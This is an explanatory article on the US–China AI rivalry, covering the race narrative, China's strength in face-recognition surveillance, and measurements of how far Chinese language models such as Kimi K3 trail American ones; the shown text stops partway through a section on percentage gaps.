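# The AI race between the United States and China: how real it is, and whether the narrative drives it

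## What does it mean to say that the United States and China are in an AI race?

"AI race" is the usual American name for the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI systems work in one of the two countries, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. People disagree about whether "race" is the right word. In July 2025 the White House opened its *AI Action Plan* by declaring that America was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in the technology. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) denies that the race is a fact. The paper compares how officials and internet users in both countries talked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025. It concludes that officials use talk of a race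 to justify spending and restrictions, and then point to the results as proof that the race is under way.

Critics and supporters of the race narrative both understand it as the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach advanced AI first and that the winner gains lasting dominance. This combines several claims, and people who accept or reject the whole narrative often have only one of them in mind.

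### The technology

The word "AI" covers both computer vision and language models, so a country can lead in one while trailing in the other. Computer vision is AI that interprets images and video. A police force can use it to match a face on a street camera with a photograph in a database, and a factory can use it to spot faulty parts. A language model works mainly on text. Its developers train it to predict the next words in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer.

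Both kinds of system are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training produces a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some companies keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the file, and the result is called an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports more than 700 million downloads of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Publishing the weights gives every competitor a working copy of the model, which is an odd thing for a developer to do if it is racing to get ahead of them.

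A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The date matters because, according to Graylin, small Qwen models that run on a phone now perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier.

Compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, ranks compute as the most important ingredient in AI. American companies design the best chips, and US export controls restrict their sale to China. A developer short of compute can save some through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this illicitly and on a large scale. Graylin answers that most developers distil one another's models.

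Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed test, and politicians use both loosely. Liu and Widder note, for example, that the White House now calls the subject of its AI talks with Beijing "superintelligence". This makes it hard to treat AGI or superintelligence as the finish line of a race.

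### Three claims inside the race narrative

The race narrative holds that China is close to the United States in capability, that China is trying to win the same contest, and that the contest has a finish line that gives lasting dominance to whoever crosses it first. Each claim can be true while the others are false. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* makes the related complaint that people argue over whether there is a race without examining the assumptions that make the race important.

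Closeness is the easiest of the three to measure, once it is clear what is being compared. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) lists a dozen or so things a country could lead in, including benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in institutions, and points out that different countries could lead in different areas. Anthropic names four fronts: model capability, domestic adoption, distribution abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It puts the American lead in models at no less than several months, while Graylin, who thinks Washington has misread the race, puts it at two or three. Graylin therefore thinks China is closer than Anthropic does, even though Anthropic is urging America to stay ahead, so closeness cannot explain their disagreement about the race.

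Sources disagree about what China wants. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and argues that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Graylin sees the two countries pursuing different goals, with America chasing AGI while China installs cheaper, good-enough AI across its industries. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), goes further, arguing that actors tied to the United States have created and spread almost the entire story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence.

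Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies it describes, replies that the Chinese Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Liu and Widder found that Xinhua, the state news agency, celebrated R1 as having put China ahead with America following. But a government can want to lead in AI, and say so, without aiming to build superintelligence before anyone else, and much of the argument over Chinese intentions conflates the two. The evidence is also weaker than either side tends to admit, because the Chinese government deliberates in private. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cautions that outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of its rules.

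Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case that the race has a finish line. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, he argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world is at stake in the race to AGI. President Trump expressed a similar view in September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

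The White House compares AI to the space race, which ended when Americans landed on the Moon. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI has no such endpoint. New military technology spreads and the follower catches up, so in their view a leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Anthropic's paper also warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage.

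Lasting dominance might still be possible without a finish line. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI. If that process compounds, a lead of a few months could gradually widen into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson consider this argument but doubt it, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Amodei's company no longer speaks of a finish line, but he still takes the danger of dominance seriously. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies".

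The word "race" combines several claims that can be true separately. China could be a few months behind and fully determined to lead in a contest that never ends, which would be a long rivalry without a final winner. Or there could be a finish line that only one country is trying to reach. Beall (2025), in testimony to a House committee, urged America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, and in the same statement said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won". He fully accepts the rivalry but rejects the idea that anyone would win its last stage. The most unstable combination is one in which China is close and a finish line exists, but Beijing has not yet decided to pursue it, because a change of mind there would be enough to start the race.

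### The claim that acting on the narrative creates the race

Critics' fourth claim is that the United States brings about a race by acting as though one were already under way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. Arbel and Tokson describe a self-fulfilling belief that works through what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm. The worry predates both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race, citing work that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published in 2018.

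The narrative can create the race only if it is at least partly false at the start. Suppose that in some starting year China was already close, was already trying to reach AGI first, and faced a real finish line. American talk of a race that year was then correct and could not have created the race. The talk might have made the race faster or more reckless, but that is a weaker claim, which a firm believer in the race could accept. Anyone who holds both that the race is a fiction and that the fiction is coming true therefore has to give a date for the change.

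Sources disagree about whether and when the AI race became real. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* said in 2019 that the race had long been established in practice. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* wrote that it began as a fiction and in important respects remained one.

Talk can also affect some parts of the narrative more than others. It can most easily change China's aims, since Beijing may adopt a goal because it believes Washington has. Policies adopted in the name of the race can also widen or narrow the capability gap. Anthropic credits export controls with holding Chinese developers back, while Graylin thinks they have spurred China to build its own chips and find more efficient methods. Talk cannot change whether AGI would bring lasting dominance, which depends on the technology and the weapons, but it can convince both governments that dominance is at stake.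 If they are wrong, they could take all the risks of haste without gaining a lasting advantage.

Even a clear change in Chinese behaviour would not show what caused it. If Beijing turned toward AGI after 2025, the cause might be American rhetoric, chip restrictions that Washington would have imposed regardless of its rhetoric, or Chinese officials having seen what the newest models can do. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* says that supporters of racing usually argue that China would race whatever America did, which denies that American rhetoric is the cause. Some supporters accept that an American push could set off a Chinese one but think the push is worthwhile anyway.

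### Race, arms race or ordinary competition

The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it. They compared it to the arms race or the space race without distinguishing between the two. The space race had a goal that one side could reach first, whereas in an arms race each state builds up its forces because the other does, and this can go on for decades with nobody winning. Much of what AI companies do resembles neither, because they are competing for customers.

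| | What each side wants | How it ends | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | To reach a particular point, such as AGI, first | One side arrives, and arriving second is worth far less | Both sides direct money and compute at the same goal, and the loser could not catch up later |
| Arms race | Military strength relative to the other | No fixed end; it may stop through agreement, exhaustion or war | Military AI programmes on each side grow in response to the other's |
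| Commercial competition | Customers, revenue and skilled staff | No end; several firms can prosper | Firms fight domestic rivals as hard as foreign ones, and market pressures explain their decisions better than state goals do |

The choice of label affects policy. If there is a finish line and coming second is ruinous, a government has a reason to accept dangers it would otherwise refuse. Calling the contest an arms race suggests arms control as a response. If the contest is mostly commercial, then, as Arbel and Tokson argue, an American lead is valuable in the same way as a lead in any other industry, and governments can weigh the costs and benefits of AI as they do for medicines or cars.

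There is some evidence for an arms race. Anthropic reports that Chinese military strategists see AI as their way to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them, and that the Chinese military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Arbel and Tokson quote the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, telling his own side that in military AI "speed wins". Both militaries are building up their use of AI, but neither account traces an increase on one side to a particular step by the other, as an arms race strictly requires.

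The commercial evidence is stronger. Graylin says Chinese developers compete with each other to survive far more than they work together against the United States. MiniMax earns roughly 70 percent of its revenue from customers abroad who pay to connect to its models, and Z.AI earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by installing systems on business clients' premises. He adds that the Chinese state can still steer these firms when it sees a critical national interest.

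People engaged in this kind of competition can experience it as an arms race. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still make his skills obsolete, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). The rivals he describes are companies, and he singles out Anthropic and OpenAI as ones he does not trust to share the best AI widely. He does not give an order from Beijing as a reason for competing.

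A race in the strict sense is the hardest of the three to establish, because it takes evidence about what governments privately want and what they would lose by coming second. Open disagreement with the metaphor does little to settle whether there is one. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run magazine Beijing Review, questions the word but still takes technological rivalry for granted. It asks only whether the two powers can keep that rivalry from becoming domination or permanent confrontation.

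## How strong is China in computer vision and surveillance, and what does that strength show?

For years the best evidence that China might be ahead in AI came from computer vision, especially face recognition. Chinese police forces bought the technology in bulk, and Chinese companies did well in American tests of it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told US senators in 2018 that American companies could fall behind Chinese ones in face recognition. Whether China's success there indicates broader strength in AI depends on what produced it.

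### How a computer recognises a face

A face recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers, then checks whether two lists are close enough to come from the same person.

1. A neural network finds the faces in an image. Software then crops and rotates each one so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place every time.
2. Another network converts the cropped face into a vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Its developers train it on millions of photographs labelled by identity, adjusting its parameters until two pictures of one person give similar vectors and pictures of different people do not.
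3. The system compares two vectors by computing a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated.
4. The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports a match whenever the score is above it.

A phone that checks its owner's face makes a single comparison, which engineers call one-to-one verification. A police search for an unknown face compares it with everyone in a database, which is called one-to-many identification. This is much harder because every extra person in the database is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold for a match.

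Suppose photographs of two different people match once in a million comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, a search of a database of N people returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is one in a million. The table also gives the result for a stricter threshold, at which photographs of different people match once in a billion comparisons.

| People in the database | Expected false matches per search (one in a million) | Chance of at least one (one in a million) | Chance of at least one (one in a billion) |
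|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 30 million | 30 | almost 100% | 3% |

The formula is only a guide, because relatives look alike and so real comparisons are not fully independent. False alarms also increase with the number of searches. A station camera that checks 100,000 passers-by a day against a watchlist of 10,000 people would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day at the looser threshold. If ten wanted people walked past and the system caught them all, 99 percent of its alarms would still be false. The stricter threshold would cut false alarms to about one a day, but the system would miss more of the wanted people, because a poor photograph of the right person also scores low.

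The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both kinds of error in algorithms submitted by developers from many countries. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches that fail to find a person who is in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share that return someone when the person searched for is not in the database. NIST (2019) distinguishes identification, which uses a score threshold, from investigation, which does not. In an investigation, the algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates, which a human expert has to review, according to the vendor page Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*. Even good algorithms need this review, because NIST found that for at least 5 percent of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish from a false match.

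### China's place in the tests and the research

Chinese companies have been at or near the top of NIST's facial recognition rankings since at least 2020, when the Beijing company DeepGlint led the one-to-one table, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. In February 2023, CloudWalk and SenseTime, also Chinese, led several categories of the one-to-many test. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* credits SenseTime with the best result among more than 300 algorithms on a mugshot database of 16 million. A year later, another Chinese company, Megvii, tied for first in one-to-one verification, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024).

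The latest results favour a French company, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which announced in August that it had achieved top results in the one-to-many test. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that, according to the company, it came first in most scenarios and in every type of mugshot search. The American developer ROC (2025) calls itself the leading American-made option. Companies advertise the categories they win. Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy on latest NIST FRTE*, for example, repeats a comparison among Western developers, which does not show how many Asian developers did better.

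Chinese companies are therefore in a leading group with French and Japanese ones. The algorithm from France's Idemia matched 99.88 percent of faces correctly in the 12-million-person mugshot category in 2023. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a false negative rate of 0.15 percent for Japan's NEC and names China's SenseTime among the best performers. Errors are now so rare that a few searches in every ten thousand can decide first place. NIST tests only the algorithms, while a working surveillance system depends as much on the number of cameras, the quality of police databases and the laws on who may search them.

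China has a clearer lead in research output. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used software to sort about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019. About 14,000 dealt with tasks useful for surveillance, such as recognising faces, counting crowds and following one person from camera to camera. Researchers at Chinese institutions produced 36 percent of these papers in 2015 and 42 percent in 2019. Their share was 56 percent in work on following a person between cameras and, according to ID Tech Wire's *China Outpaces West in Surveillance Research, Report Suggests*, 39 percent in face recognition.

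Yet Chinese computer vision researchers did not focus unusually heavily on surveillance. It was the subject of 6 percent of their papers, compared with 4 percent in the United States and the European Union and between 7 and 8 percent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China led in surveillance research mainly because it published so much on computer vision overall, which accounted for 39 percent of its AI research, compared with 30 percent worldwide.

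The restriction to English probably understates China's share. CSET's *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces* found that people affiliated with the Chinese police and military publish the overwhelming majority of their AI research in Chinese, and that computer vision is their most active subfield. But a count of papers gives trivial and important papers the same weight, and it misses whatever companies keep secret.

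### The surveillance companies and their largest customer

SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk began as computer vision specialists, while Hikvision and Dahua are camera manufacturers that added AI to their hardware. All six have sold to Chinese police forces and are under American sanctions. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put five of them on its Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and it added CloudWalk the following year. American companies need a licence to export technology to a listed firm. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in the four vision specialists, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua surveillance equipment for the American market. The listings did not keep these companies from competing. SenseTime, CloudWalk and Megvii achieved their 2023 and 2024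 results, in tests run by a Commerce Department laboratory, after they had been listed.

The Chinese state was the largest customer of these face recognition companies and also supplied one of their main inputs, data. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) explain in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* that a face recognition company needs video of the same faces from many angles, which Chinese police collect in enormous quantities. A company that wins a police contract gains access to such footage and can then reuse the data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a product for shops. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images, the size of the largest database in the table above.

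This benefit is hard to measure because police may choose companies that would have grown anyway, so the three economists compared only companies that had won police contracts. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and 28,023 public security contracts from 2013 to 2019. They called a contract data-rich if the police force's prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median. They counted the software products that each company registered with the government before and after its first contract.

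Three years after a data-poor contract, a company had registered about 5.8 more commercial products than the general trend would predict, compared with about 7.7 more after a data-rich contract. The difference of 1.9 products, or 20.2 percent of the earlier level, is the estimated effect of the additional data. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9 percent. Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, but both groups had produced software at similar rates before winning their contracts, so the additional data plausibly caused the difference. Registered products are a crude measure of innovation, although the result held when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases.

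Political unrest increases the demand for this technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news sources recorded in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Because a third factor, such as rapid economic growth, could have raised both, the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from protests elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

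The technology also seems to suppress protest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, which would distort a simple comparison between places, so the economists measured how much unrest followed when the weather favoured protest. Where police had a stock of face recognition AI one standard deviation larger, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. AI bought by bodies outside the security services, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect of this kind, so the result probably does not reflect a general difference between modern and backward local governments.

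Suppliers also benefited from the unrest. Within two years of winning a first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of them were for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues call this a mutually reinforcing relationship between autocracy and innovation, but they accept that most of the new products were small advances. They also decline to conclude that Chinese AI innovation as a whole is rooted mainly in repression.

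*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States came second with 215. Chinese sellers reached 83 of the hundred largest economies, and American sellers reached 57.

China's lead looks narrow when measured by the number of deals, but it is unusual compared with China's exports of other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. After allowing for distance and the size of each economy, Beraja and colleagues found that China was about as likely as other countries to export those technologies. For surveillance AI, its chance of trading with a given country was 47 percentage points higher than that pattern would predict. China's sales leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies, which bought more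 from it in years of unrest, while American sales showed no such political tilt. The economists relied largely on public announcements and knew the value of only about 5 percent of the deals, so their figures are a better guide to who bought the systems than to how much buyers spent.

### Why the advantage did not carry over to language models

Many people once treated face recognition as representative of AI in general. In an earlier summary of their work, *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020) wrote that China had become a world leader in developing AI and used evidence from face recognition companies to explain why. This was reasonable at the time, because computer vision accounted for almost a third of new AI papers in 2020 and data looked like what every kind of AI needed most. If that were true, a government with many millions of cameras would have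 a lasting advantage.

Language models need writing about everything from contract law to computer programming, which police footage of faces could not supply. Much of the most useful text was in English on the open web, where American companies could collect it as easily as Chinese ones.

China's cheap labour for labelling data also helped less with language models. Face recognition networks need labels showing which photographs are of the same person, and China had many low-paid workers to add them, as well as a national system of identity photographs. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a passage, so the text already contains the right answer. People still rate and correct its responses later in training, but that is a smaller part of the work and often requires specialists.

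Compute is the largest difference between face recognition and language models. A typical face recognition network has tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, and a modest set of chips can train it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters, and training it took a supercomputer. The compute that American export controls targeted therefore mattered far more for language models than for face recognition.

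The two technologies also had different early customers. Police forces would pay for accuracy at one narrow task, which gave vision companies income and a clear target. Developers of general-purpose language models had to spend heavily for years before anyone knew who would buy the result, so they needed investors willing to fund open-ended research. The American technology industry had plenty of such investors.

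The vision companies' record in language models supports this account. SenseTime has built language models, but the Chinese models that attracted the most attention abroad came from Alibaba, an e-commerce company, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. If police data and contracts gave companies a general advantage in AI, the companies that received them should have produced China's best language models. Sanctions complicate the comparison, because the sanctioned companies had trouble buying American chips several years before Washington restricted sales to China as a whole. That could explain part of SenseTime's disadvantage against Alibaba, but not why DeepSeek did so well with no history of police contracts.

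Some of China's skill in vision did help language models, both in China and elsewhere. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing found that image networks with many layers were much easier to train if each group of layers could pass its input straight through and add its own changes. Designers of language models adopted these shortcuts and still use them. The researchers had published the idea, so it gave China no lead. They also worked for an American company, which shows how hard it is to credit research to one country.

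China's lead in surveillance is good evidence that it can turn government demand and government data into competitive products, but it is a poor guide to fields where progress is limited by other resources. Someone extrapolating from face recognition in 2020 would have expected China to lead in language models too, yet its best models are months behind the American frontier. That lag doesn't make Chinese surveillance weak, because police don't need the world's best language model to follow someone through a railway station.

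Even in surveillance, the scale of use is partly a political choice. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, although nearby companies could have supplied it. China's larger deployment reflects what its government wants and its law permits, as well as what its engineers can do. Camera counts are therefore a poor measure of technical progress, because they can make American legal limits look like technical weakness.

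### Models that see, and robots

Frontier models now accept images as well as text, so vision and language are harder to separate as fields. In a common design, the system cuts a picture into small squares, converts each square into a vector and feeds the vectors into the same network that processes words. The model can then describe a scene, read a chart or answer a question about a photograph. This kind of vision improves with the large training runs and broad research that language models need, so access to police cameras gives Chinese companies less of an advantage in vision than it used to.

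Surveillance is coming to rely on language models. *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how the Chinese Communist Party uses them to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Progress in general-purpose AI can therefore strengthen surveillance even when it comes from outside the surveillance industry. Being somewhat behind the frontier may matter little here, because a model that can flag suspicious posts or summarise police reports is useful whether or not an American company has a better one.

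Matching a face against millions of others is still largely a job for specialist systems. The companies that compete for the top of NIST's face recognition rankings sell systems designed for that purpose, and some frontier developers train their general models to refuse to name strangers in photographs. The distinction between specialist systems and general models has weakened, however, for understanding what is happening in a picture.

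China's strengths may carry over better to robotics. A robot has to recognise objects and judge distances, and it learns from recordings of physical work. Few such recordings exist on the web, so somebody has to operate the machines to make them. China has the factories to do this in, and in recent years it has installed more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. Its companies could benefit from factory data much as SenseTime and Megvii benefited from police footage.

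This is so far an argument by analogy. The contract studies cover only face recognition, and Beraja and colleagues' trade data, which end in 2021, show no general Chinese export advantage in the group of technologies that includes robots. Robots that follow spoken instructions and plan unfamiliar tasks also need large general models, so a shortage of compute could slow their development. China's factories will matter most if recordings of physical work prove harder to obtain than chips.

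## How far behind are China's best language models?

Most broad measurements from 2026 put China's best language models four to eight months behind America's, although some tests show almost no gap. Three years ago, they were more than a year behind. Estimates differ partly because Chinese developers are much stronger at some tasks than at others, and partly because people use "behind" for different quantities.

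### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

In 2023, American technology executives warned that regulating AI would let China overtake the United States. "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a Foreign Affairs article by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, replied that June that Chinese language models were well behind and that the fear was a poor argument against regulation. Later measurements support their assessment of the models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, no Chinese model surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

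DeepSeek closed much of that distance in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such models in September 2024 but had kept its training method secret. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted many mathematics and programming problems, software checked the answers, and training made the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The company published the method and the weights. R1 scored between OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, and the stronger o1, from that December, on Epoch AI's general scale.

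Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, caused a second shock on 16 July 2026 with Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. In a test of front-end coding (writing the part of a website that users see), it finished above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest flagships of the two leading American companies. Axios reported the result in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But within days K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old American model, on Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics.

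### How to put models on one scale

A capability lag is how long ago the leading country's best model reached the level of the follower's current best. Measuring it requires a scale that covers both models. A single benchmark rarely provides one for long, because models go from nearly all failing it to nearly all passing it in a year or two.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. It borrows from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different papers. The expected score of model i on benchmark j is

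score = σ(α_j × (C_i − D_j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_i is the model's capability. D_j is the benchmark's difficulty, defined as the capability a model needs to score 50 percent. The slope, α_j, is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all recorded scores. Models do not all need to have taken the same tests, because overlapping tests link them. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024, the highest capability score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

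The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a simpler version. CAISI (2026) estimates each task's difficulty but not its slope, and weights five fields equally: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of benchmarks, with 58 percent of the weight on tests of agents and short programming tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argues that this makes the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability, because it doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is.

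### Looking backward and looking forward

On a given capability scale, the backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which analysts can work out from past records. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, so estimating it requires a forecast. The two lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed, and the forward-looking lag is longer if the follower improves more slowly.

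Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Measuring the lag from the release of the American model just above it gives a low estimate, and measuring from the release of the one just below gives a high estimate. The table applies this method to scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, using only American models that set a record when they came out.

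| Chinese model | Release | ECI | American records just below and above | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 to 8.3 |
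| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, updated | August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 to 8.0 |

R1 came closer to the American frontier than any Chinese model released in the following 17 months. It is also misleading to judge all of China by DeepSeek just because the company is famous. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.0 and was only five to six and a half months behind the frontier, four days before V4 Pro came out.

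By the same scores, China took 9.4 months to match OpenAI's o3, 8.0 for GPT-5, 6.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 7.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 5.3 for GPT-5.3 Codex. These times are reasonable evidence that the gap narrowed between early 2025 and July 2026, though each score has a margin of error of two or three points, or about two months of progress at the average pace.

### Kimi K3 measured three ways

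When K3 came out, scaling01 calculated its lag on both indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old, which gives a backward-looking lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 put it between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, for a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI later raised the score to 157.3, which is still between those two models.

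The third calculation forecast when Chinese companies would match Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April 2026 but had given only to selected organisations. Its ECI was probably about 161. scaling01 extended Moonshot's past progress in a straight line and expected the company to reach that level in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement. The same method gave 8.8 months for Z.ai and 11 months for the best Chinese models from any company.

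Two choices explain most of the difference between the one-month and nine-month estimates. Using an index that covers more hard mathematics and science, instead of one weighted towards coding and agents, adds three to four months. Forecasting when China will match a stronger model, instead of counting back to one K3 had already matched, adds about as much again. The long-run projections differ even more. If each country keeps to its trend, China overtakes the United States on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catches up on the ECI.

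K3 was strongest in the areas that the first index rewards. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or long documents. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. That skill is unusually valuable because it speeds up AI research.

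Kimi K3 was weak at offensive cybersecurity when the British and American government institutes tested it in July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked K3 to turn each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the strongest models achieved it for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It still completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, so it is not harmless even though it trails those models.

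Even the ECI figure is imprecise, since the 90 percent confidence interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. A score at the bottom of that range would put K3 more than seven months behind, and a score at the top would put it about three or four months behind.

### What a gap of a few percent means

Many headlines give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the figure had fallen to a record low of around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

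The size of a percentage gap depends heavily on the test, so these numbers don't mean that Chinese models are 97 percent as capable as American ones. For two imaginary models with ECI scores of 157 and 162, roughly as far apart as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, the formula above predicts the following results on three benchmarks that all have a slope of 0.2.

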